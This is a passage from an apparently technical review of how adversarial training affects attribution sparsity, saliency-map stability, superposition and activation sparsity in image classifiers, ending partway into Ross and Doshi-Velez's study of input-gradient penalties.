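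$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,u) = \big[F(x)-F(u)\big]\,\frac{(x_i-u_i)\,w_i}{\langle x-u,\,w\rangle}$$

A feature with zero weight gets a score of zero, so sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions.

Chalasani and colleagues also connected adversarial training to stability, meaning that an explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. They wanted to limit the largest change in the attributions within the budget. Instead of comparing two attribution vectors that share a baseline, they computed integrated gradients of the loss along the path from x to a perturbed input x′. They argued that this quantity should not be very different. For the same one-layer networks, they then proved that

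$$L(x) + \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\big\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)$$

The scores along the path add up to the change in the loss. Under the worst perturbation, every feature raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, so no scores cancel and the sum of their absolute values equals the increase in the loss. Training with this stability penalty is therefore the same as adversarial training. The proof relies on the network having a single layer, and the result covers only this version of stability.

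### Gini values in experiments

Testing the theory on larger networks requires a number for sparsity. Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. For an attribution vector, it takes the absolute values of the d entries and sorts them from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ to v₍d₎:

$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The index is 0 if all entries are equal, and nearly 1 if a long vector has only one nonzero entry. The vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) has an index of 0.45 even though none of its entries is zero. Multiplying a vector by a constant does not change its index.

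The team trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using the same architectures as Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, one describing mushrooms and the other emails. For comparison, they trained networks without adversarial training but with ℓ1 weight regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and is a standard way to make weights sparse. Because most MNIST pixels are black, even a standard network's attributions can be fairly sparse on that dataset, so the team reported how much each method raised the Gini index above that of a standard network. DeepSHAP in the table is a second attribution method.

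| Dataset and attribution method | Gini gain, adversarial | Clean accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 weights | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, DeepSHAP | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepSHAP | 0.08 | 4.7% | 0.003 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
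| Mushrooms, integrated gradients | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Emails, integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

Weight regularisation did almost as well as adversarial training on the two tabular datasets, where the models have one layer and both objectives include the ℓ1 norm of the weights. It was much less effective on the image datasets. Adversarial training also gave sparser attributions at similar accuracy when the strength of both methods was varied. In a deep network, a pixel affects the output through many weights in several layers, so its gradient entry can be large even if most of those weights are zero. Adversarial training penalises the gradient directly, which would explain the difference.

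The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget in this experiment was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. Adversarial training can therefore make gradients sparser even when the budget is too small to reduce clean accuracy much or provide much protection.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found gains of similar size in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the average Gini value from 0.77 to 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.61 to 0.71 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, the average rose only from 0.63 to 0.66.

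### A theorem for two-layer networks

A penalty of size ε times the gradient norm becomes negligible as ε approaches zero, but if many classifiers fit the data equally well, it can still determine which one training selects. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. The theorem covers networks with two layers of weights and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Each of the m hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

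The objective in the theorem has three parts:

$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \varepsilon_n\,\mathrm{TV}_{\varepsilon_n} \;+\; \lambda_n\,\text{weight decay}$$

Here n is the number of training examples, and λₙ sets the strength of weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. For each example, the middle part measures how far an attacker can push the network's output in the wrong direction, divided by ε. For class 1, that distance is the output at x minus the lowest output within the budget. For class 0, it is the highest output within the budget minus the output at x. As the budget shrinks, each ratio approaches the dual norm of the gradient at x.

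The theorem describes what happens as the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero. The budget must shrink slowly enough relative to the growth of the data and the network, and the ratio λₙ/εₙ must approach a positive constant α. One permitted choice is as many hidden units as training examples, with εₙ = λₙ = n^(−1/3). Under these conditions, the networks that minimise the objective contain a subsequence that converges to a classifier f with two properties. It has the lowest average loss that any classifier of this type can reach on the whole data distribution, and among all classifiers with that loss it minimises

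$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\big] + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The quantity [f]ᴮ measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent it. With ℓ∞ attacks, the other term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For a linear classifier, the whole expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles a standard penalty for making weights sparse.

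Lunk and colleagues illustrated the selection with points in a plane. In a central square, both labels were equally likely, so no decision boundary there was better than another. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through the square that followed individual training points. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary made largely of horizontal and vertical lines. The output changes along only one coordinate across such a line, so one of the two gradient entries is zero. Training against ℓ2 attacks also produced a simple boundary, but it ran roughly diagonally, so both entries are nonzero.

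The theorem does not cover deep networks. Its objective matches the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues only for special losses, which do not include cross-entropy, the loss that most people use. The theorem also requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as the perturbation budget, and its extension to more than two classes is expected but unproven. It establishes that the gradients have a small ℓ1 norm, which encourages sparsity, but does not quantify how sparse they will be.

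### ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training compared

Lunk and colleagues also measured larger networks. One of their measures was the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This share rises if the whole gradient becomes smaller, even if its pattern stays the same. Adversarial training does make gradients smaller, so a threshold alone can't separate weak gradients from sparse ones. They therefore added Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the overall size. For a vector v with d entries, it is

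$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. The vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) has a Hoyer sparsity of 0.61 and a Gini index of 0.45, so values of the two measures are not comparable.

The researchers first trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to separate frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer sparsity of the input gradients was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the objective from the theorem. The closeness of the last two values makes it more plausible that the theorem's explanation also applies to ordinary adversarial training, at least for such small networks.

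They then trained ResNet-18 networks on all of CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets, repeating each run with five random seeds. Larger budgets gave sparser gradients by both measures. Even small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy lowered the ℓ1 norm considerably and made the gradients sparser. The ImageNet networks published by Salman and colleagues followed the same pattern. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, though. In a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 1/255, most entries were much closer to zero than in the standard network.

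In another experiment, the team trained ResNet-18 networks against ℓ2 attacks. This changed the clean and robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradients, but the Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and it fell as the attack budget grew. Stronger weight decay without an attack had little effect on sparsity. These results fit the dual-norm account well, because they separate the effect of the ℓ∞ attack from that of robust training in general.

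They also suggest that gradients can be recognisable without being unusually sparse. Tsipras and colleagues' ImageNet networks were trained with an ℓ2 budget, and their gradients followed the edges of objects. The networks whose representations Engstrom and colleagues inverted were also trained with an ℓ2 budget. Nobody in these studies measured Hoyer sparsity on those networks, so the comparison is indirect, but it is still a reason to treat sparsity and human alignment as separate properties. A network with sparse gradients also need not have sparse activations.

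### Choosing the structure of the gradient

If the attacker's norm determines the penalty, researchers can choose the penalty they want and look for an attack that produces it. Gong and colleagues do this by replacing the fixed budget with a cost h(δ) that the attacker pays for each perturbation:

$$\max_\delta\; \big[L(x+\delta) - h(\delta)\big] \;\approx\; L(x) + h^*\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

The function h\*, called the Fenchel conjugate of h, gives the largest value of δ·g − h(δ) that the attacker can reach for a gradient g. If h is zero within the ℓ∞ budget and infinite outside it, h\* is again the ℓ1 penalty. Gong and colleagues work out three other choices of h.

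Limiting the ℓ2 length of the perturbation in each patch of the image gives a penalty that adds up the ℓ2 lengths of the gradient over the patches. This penalty tends to make the gradient zero across whole patches, so the pixels with nonzero gradients form connected areas instead of isolated dots.

In another variant, the attacker is penalized only for shifting a pixel by more than ε₁, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. This produces the elastic net, which combines an ℓ1 penalty with a squared ℓ2 penalty. Gong and colleagues expect it to make the pattern of zeros more stable than an ℓ1 penalty alone would.

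The remaining alternative uses a map of where people look in an image. Changes to pixels that people ignore count less toward the size of the attacker's perturbation, so training discourages the network from relying on those pixels. The penalty is a weighted sum of the squared gradient entries, with larger weights on the ignored pixels.

Gong and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that clean up a gradient picture after training. In one of their examples, setting small entries to zero lowered a score measuring fidelity to the original gradient by more than 82%. Changing the training avoids this drop because the picture still shows the network's own gradient. The team reports sparser and more connected gradients on standard image datasets. The derivation relies on the same linear approximation, so it is least certain for large perturbations.

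### Stability and faithfulness of sparse maps

A picture of attribution scores is often called a saliency map. A sparse map is easier to read, but it can still change for no good reason or highlight pixels that matter little to the network. Bhusal and colleagues tested for both problems by comparing standard and adversarially trained networks on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset.

They measured stability in two ways. Input-side stability is the similarity between an image's map before and after noise is added, as long as the prediction stays the same. Adversarial training improved it on all three datasets. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output scores. A high value means the map changes a lot while the scores hardly change.

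The team measured faithfulness by removing the pixels with the highest importance in the map and recording how quickly accuracy dropped. A faster drop means higher faithfulness. The table shows the average faithfulness of the plain gradient of the predicted class's score, first for the standard network and then for the adversarially trained one.

| Dataset | Gini index | Output-side instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
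|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Output-side stability got worse on every dataset, also with integrated gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, the maps became much sparser without becoming more faithful. On CIFAR-10, faithfulness improved somewhat. ImageNette is a weak test because its adversarially trained network reached only 12.2% robust accuracy under PGD.

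Both stability results can be true because output-side stability measures how much the map changes relative to the output scores. Noise barely changes a robust network's scores, so even a small change in the map can be large by comparison. Part of the deterioration may therefore come from steadier outputs rather than more erratic maps.

Bhusal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for caution. For a one-layer network f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), the change in the gradient between x and x′ is at most

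$$\Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|_2^2\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

The second derivative H″ measures how quickly the slope of the output changes, so a stable map needs low curvature as well as moderate weights. The first-order penalty in adversarial training limits the size of the gradient but has no term for how quickly the gradient changes from one image to the next. The equivalence that Chalasani and colleagues proved does not cover this either, because it concerns attributions of a change in the loss.

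To remedy this, Bhusal and colleagues added a block near the start of the network that blurs its feature maps, then trained the network adversarially. The plain gradients stayed about as sparse, and output-side instability fell on every dataset, to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, 2.54 on CIFAR-10 and 2.77 on ImageNette, though it was still higher than in the standard networks.

The team then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from all three kinds of network on a five-point scale. When students rated whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision, the average was 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those with the blurring block. The average trust ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. Some participants said the maps from adversarially trained networks were sharper but missing parts of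 the object. The students could not check the maps against what the networks had used, so their ratings measure how convincing a map looks. On Fashion-MNIST, one of the two datasets in the survey, adversarial training had barely changed the measured faithfulness.

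## Whether activations inside robust networks are sparser

Sparse input gradients do not imply sparse activations, because many units could respond to an image even if the loss depended strongly on only a few of its pixels. Robust networks look denser than standard ones when researchers count active channels. But when they break activations down into learned features, some robust networks appear to use fewer features than standard ones, and others more.

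### Dense and redundant feature maps

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations with one entry per position in the image. Carletti and colleagues call a map active if at least one entry exceeds a threshold τ_act, and densely active if at least a share τ_dens of its entries do. They set τ_dens to 0.95, so a 7 by 7 map needs at least 47 entries above the threshold to count as densely active. Other high values of τ_dens gave similar results. The paper gives no value for τ_act, though zero would be a natural choice after a ReLU.

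For each block of layers, the team counted the maps that were densely active on every image in the dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used standard ResNet-18 networks and robust ones trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.5 to 4. On ImageNet, they used the networks published by Salman and colleagues, which included ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Robust networks had more of these maps than standard ones in every architecture and dataset, and the number mostly rose with the training budget.

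ReLU changes only negative values, so it has no effect on a map that is always positive. Carletti and colleagues infer that robust networks make less use of their nonlinearities and can therefore represent only simpler functions. They also speculate that the always-dense maps regulate the flow of information through the others, but did not test this. Their count covers only the always-dense maps, so a robust network could have more of these and still activate fewer of the remaining maps for any given image.

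The team also measured redundancy. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of active maps, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern up to a scale factor. They grouped maps with a similarity above 0.95 and called a map redundant if its group had more than one member. Robust networks had more redundant maps, especially the larger ones, and a higher average similarity between maps. Wide standard networks also had more redundant maps than narrow ones, so redundancy is not unique to robust training.

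Density and redundancy are related under these definitions. Cosine similarity does not subtract each map's average, so two maps with large positive values everywhere have a high similarity even if they vary differently. For example, the two-entry maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) vary in opposite directions, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. Part of the measured redundancy may therefore result from the density.

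### Superposition and interference

A channel may not be the right unit to count. Much research on the internals of networks assumes that a layer represents each feature, such as "striped" or "has a beak", as a direction in activation space. The activation vector h is then a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of that feature in the image. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than 20 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

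Overlap causes interference. If the directions have length 1, reading feature j from the activations gives

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The summed interference from other features in the same image is usually small because most features are absent from any one image, and a network can suppress what remains with a negative bias before a ReLU. However, an attacker can change many features slightly, each in the direction that increases the total interference.

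Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. They tested the idea in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and tries to restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

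The columns of W are the 100 feature directions. If they all have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, an ℓ2 attack of a given length can then shift the reading of one feature √5, or about 2.2, times as much as it could if the directions did not overlap.

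Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by training 30 networks and varying the probability that a feature is present in the data from 1 down to 0.1. Rarer features interfere less often, so the networks represented more of them. To measure this, they summed the squared lengths of the columns of W and divided by the number of hidden units. Learned features have a length of about 1, so the result approximates the number of features per dimension.

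They then attacked the networks with ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension generally suffered more damage, with a correlation of about 0.99 when the attacks were constructed analytically. Vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension at the same level of data sparsity. They also compared one robust and one non-robust network in detail. The mean interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust network, and attacked inputs activated many interfering features there but few in the robust one.

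In the toy model, then, changing superposition affects how robust the network is, and training for robustness also changes superposition. Robust networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so Gorton and Lewis suspected that how the features overlap also matters. The result may not carry over to image classifiers, because the toy network has to reproduce its inputs and "vulnerability" means a larger reconstruction error, whereas an image classifier can discard most of its input.

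### Sparse autoencoders on robust ResNet-18 networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them directly and used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. The TopK version can use only k directions per vector, so its reconstruction error should be larger if a layer has many overlapping features active at once.

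Gorton and Lewis applied this to ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They first standardised the activations, because their size differs between networks trained with different budgets. With k at 8, 16 and 32, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that robust training reduces superposition, and write that they know of no other change that could lower the reconstruction error.

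Redundancy is a possible explanation. If 100 channels consisted of 50 identical pairs, the activations would vary in at most 50 independent directions, and a dictionary could rebuild them with fewer entries whether or not the features overlapped. Standardising removes differences in average and scale, but leaves the correlations between channels. Carletti and colleagues found more redundant feature maps in robust ImageNet networks from the same collection, including ResNet-18 networks with budgets of 3 and 5. This explanation is untested, but one could check it by rebuilding the activations from a fixed number of principal components, a method that uses correlations but does not look for sparse features.

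In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that untested confounds limit what reconstruction error can establish about the number of features or their interference. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their proxies may miss part of the phenomenon, and that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

The reconstruction result suggests sparser activations and the count of dense feature maps suggests denser ones, but the two are compatible because a channel can be active on every image even if the feature it responds to is rare. Suppose a channel has the value 5 on most images and 6 when a rare feature is present. Carletti and colleagues' method would count it as dense because it is active on every image. After the average is subtracted, an autoencoder needs a dictionary entry for that channel only when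 the feature appears.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries were active on ordinary and attacked images, averaging each count over 100,000 images. The larger counts below must come from their autoencoders with an ℓ1 sparsity penalty, because the other type they trained, TopK, allowed at most 32 active entries.

| Part of the ResNet-18 | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
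| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The jump from about 126 to 351 in the last stage fits the idea that PGD works by disturbing many features at once. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more entries for any unfamiliar vector, and the comparison doesn't test this because it includes no images with random noise of the same size. The counts also describe how a network reacts to attacks, not whether robust networks are sparser on ordinary images.

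### Effective features can rise or fall

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction with another measure and got mixed results. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but looked at how evenly the activity was distributed over the dictionary. For each entry i, they added up its activations over all images and divided by the total for all entries, which gives a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

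$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four entries with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the count is about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, F, by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

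The team adversarially trained small networks on up to ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

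In the full-width ResNet-18, the first convolution and the first stage lost up to half of their effective features, while the last two stages gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the width, the increase in the last stages disappeared and the decrease in the first layers became smaller. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features to become robust, while networks short of capacity lose some.

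The rule did not hold in some networks, where weak adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. The team could not explain this. The feature counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they can be used to compare networks measured in the same way, but not to determine how many features a network really has.

This account might reconcile the two studies. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ResNet-18 is fairly small, so adversarial training on ImageNet could reduce the network's features even though adversarial training on CIFAR-10's ten classes increases them in late stages. But the measures also differ. Reconstruction error with a fixed k depends on how many features a single activation vector contains, while F depends on how evenly the network uses its features across the dataset. A robust network could use a wider range of features overall but fewer at a time.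 Testing this would require applying both measures to the same networks.

Bereska and colleagues argue that having fewer features cannot by itself explain why robust networks are easier to interpret, because adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features. They suggest that the training may instead replace obscure features with richer ones that people recognise, but they did not measure whether people recognised the features.

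### How the arrangement of features affects attacks

Interference could still cause adversarial examples even though some networks gain both features and robustness, because its effect depends on which directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack that moves an image from class 1 to class 2 shifts the activations along (−1, 1). This shift does not change the score of class 3 if its direction is (0.71, 0.71), but lowers it sharply if its direction is (0.71, −0.71). Both networks fit three classes into two dimensions, but the best attack uses the inputs for class 3 only in the second network.

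More generally, for a linear network that maps inputs to activations by a matrix E and reads class c along w_c, the ℓ2 attack that most increases the score of class b relative to class a is

$$\delta \;\propto\; E^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$$

Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks on an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Superposition alone can therefore make a network vulnerable.

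The team next inserted a narrow layer before the final classifier of vision transformers and trained them on photographs. In a CIFAR-10 network with two units in this layer, the overlap between class directions correlated at 0.89 with how attacks affected the scores of uninvolved classes. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation dropped to 0.16.

Less overlap did not make these transformers much more robust, however. As the layer widened from two units to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these accuracies that the vulnerability is not simply due to a lack of capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap in the final classifier is not the main weakness of these networks, though features may still interfere in earlier layers.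 The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they leave the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

### Feature purification

An earlier theory, from *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), explains adversarial vulnerability without superposition. It assumes that each input is a sum of a few hidden features plus noise. The feature directions are at right angles to one another, so there are no more of them than input dimensions. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is trained to predict a label that depends on a weighted sum of the features.

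During ordinary training, a hidden unit's weights come to point mainly along one feature or a few, but they also collect tiny components along a great many others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this residue a dense mixture. If M_j is the direction of feature j, the weights of a unit devoted to feature 1 look roughly like

$$w \;\approx\; a\,M_1 + \sum_{j\neq 1} b_j\,M_j, \qquad |b_j| \ll |a|$$

Suppose there are 10,000 features and each small component bⱼ has size 0.01. If the signs are random, an ordinary input with 20 active features of strength 1 changes the mixture's total by only about 0.01 × √20, or 0.04. An attacker can shift every feature by 0.005 in the most harmful direction, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5. The mixture then adds 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.5, to the unit's input. Without the mixture, the same perturbation would change the unit's input by about 0.005 times a.

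The attacker could also put the whole length of 0.5 into one feature, but that would affect only the units devoted to it. The spread-out perturbation affects all units with similar mixtures, and their small errors add up in the output.

Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the main component largely intact. Allen-Zhu and Li call this purification. They prove that, in their setting, ordinary training produces a network that fails under perturbations of a certain size, while adversarial training with a one-step attack makes it resistant to every perturbation of that size. They also prove that no linear classifier can achieve this resistance. Experiments on CIFAR-10 illustrate the same effect in deeper networks, although the proof covers only the artificial data and a single hidden layer.

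Purification makes weights sparser when expressed in terms of the true features. It doesn't necessarily make fewer units active, since a unit with clean weights and a high bias can respond to every image. The theory is therefore compatible with the dense feature maps that Carletti and colleagues found. As in the interference account, an attacker combines many small effects, but here the overlap is between a unit's weights and irrelevant features, and the features themselves don't overlap.

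### Sparse classifiers on deep features

Even if a representation has few zeros, the final classifier might need only a small part of it. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They froze trained networks, including a standard and a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, and fitted new final classifiers to the 2,048 entries of their representations. An elastic net penalty on the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero. By varying the penalty's strength, they produced a series of classifiers and could choose one that balanced sparsity against accuracy.

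About 20 entries per class were enough to keep accuracy close to that of the original classifier, which uses all 2,048. A person can inspect 20 entries, and this is easier in robust networks because maximising an entry produces a recognisable picture.

These classifiers have sparse weights, but the activations they take as input are unchanged. Sparse classifiers also worked on the standard network, which shows that a class decision can depend on a small part of the representation in either kind of network. Their success is therefore not evidence that robust training makes representations sparser.

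### Forcing activations to be sparse

If sparse activations cause robustness, imposing them should make a network more robust. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried this in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They replaced ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, so the layer is sparse on every input.

The rule also makes the network's output jump. With k = 1, the activations (3.00, 2.99) become (3.00, 0). A minute change to the image might turn them into (2.99, 3.00), which become (0, 3.00), a completely different input to the next layer. The gradient describes only what happens while the winners stay the same, so it doesn't reflect the switch. Xiao and colleagues intended this, because frequent jumps make it hard for an attacker to follow the gradient.

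A defence that works this way risks gradient masking. In the RobustBench evaluation described earlier, k-winners-take-all lost more than half of its measured robust accuracy once the attackers added restarts. Sparse activations alone do not make a network robust, even if adversarial training turns out to produce them.

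## Penalising input gradients during ordinary training

Since adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on the input gradient, researchers have also tried training with the penalty alone. This method uses only unaltered images and doesn't require a robust network as a teacher.

### Double backpropagation

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient to the cross-entropy loss:

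$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\, L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 \,\Big]$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when small changes to the pixels would change the loss a lot.

Drucker and Le Cun had proposed this in the early 1990s under the name "double backpropagation", using a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data, not to defend against attacks. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had the same aim and reported consistent accuracy gains on ordinary image classification.

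An update on a single MNIST digit works as follows. The network computes its ten probabilities and the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives from the output backwards, normally stops once it has the derivatives for the weights. Here it continues to the pixels and gives the input gradient g. The algorithm squares the 784 entries of g, adds them up, multiplies the sum by λ and adds the result to the loss. It then differentiates this total with respect to the weights. Since g itself depends on the weights, the penalty contributes

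$$\nabla_\theta\big(\lambda\|g\|_2^2\big) = 2\lambda\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

The matrix ∂g/∂θ contains second derivatives, each taken once with respect to a pixel and once with respect to a weight. Software avoids forming this matrix by treating the forward pass and the first backward pass as one network of twice the depth and backpropagating through it. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) credits this view to Drucker and Le Cun. The weights then move a small step against the derivative of the total loss, as in ordinary training.

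In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with one-step attacks roughly tripled it. Penalised networks also seemed to need more batches to reach high accuracy.

A weakness of the method is that training can lower the penalty on an image by making the classifier more confident, without making it more robust. For example, in a one-layer classifier with the logistic loss and a label y of +1 or −1, the input gradient is −ypw, where w is the weight vector and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. The penalty is therefore λp²‖w‖². If w has length 5 and p is 0.1 for some image, the penalty is 0.25λ. Doubling all the weights leaves the decision boundary where it was, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before, but p falls to 0.012 and the penalty to about 0.015λ. Images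 near the boundary discourage this change because their penalty rises. For an image exactly on the boundary, p stays at 0.5 and the penalty rises from 6.25λ to 25λ.

### Tests on digits and letters

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) converted to greyscale, and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Their network was much like Mądry and colleagues' digit network. They compared four versions of it:

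- an undefended network,
- a network with the gradient penalty,
- a network trained on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3,
- a network with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first.

They then attacked each version and tested the resulting images on all four.

The penalised networks kept high accuracy on examples made for the other three. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at perturbation sizes up to the one used in its training, and the penalty generally did better at larger sizes. Ross and Doshi-Velez had chosen λ for accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from a validation set, while keeping accuracy on clean images to at least 97% of its usual level, so their tuning favoured this kind of test.

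Results under direct attack were less favourable. Ross and Doshi-Velez write that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". Ross (2018) reports in his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, that under direct FGSM attacks the penalised networks were generally more accurate than undefended ones, but their accuracy fell faster than that of adversarially trained networks as the budget grew.

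Examples made for a penalised network fooled all the other networks about equally well. An attacker could therefore train a penalised substitute and use examples made for it. On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and FGSM examples was the most robust to direct attacks and to examples from ordinary networks, but it still failed on examples made for a penalised network. Resistance to transferred examples is weak evidence of robustness in any case, and here it depends on which substitute the attacker uses.

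Distillation failed in a different way. On MNIST and notMNIST, the distilled networks' gradients were small enough to round to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. A targeted version of the attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, had usable gradients and fooled the distilled networks easily. The penalised networks' gradients were similar in size under both attacks, so these networks did not mask gradients in this way.

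### A pilot study with 11 people

Some attacks on the penalised networks changed the picture so much that it looked like the target digit. Accuracy is a poor measure in such cases, because if an attack turns an 8 into a convincing 3, a network that classifies it as a 3 is marked wrong. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore asked 11 people what they saw.

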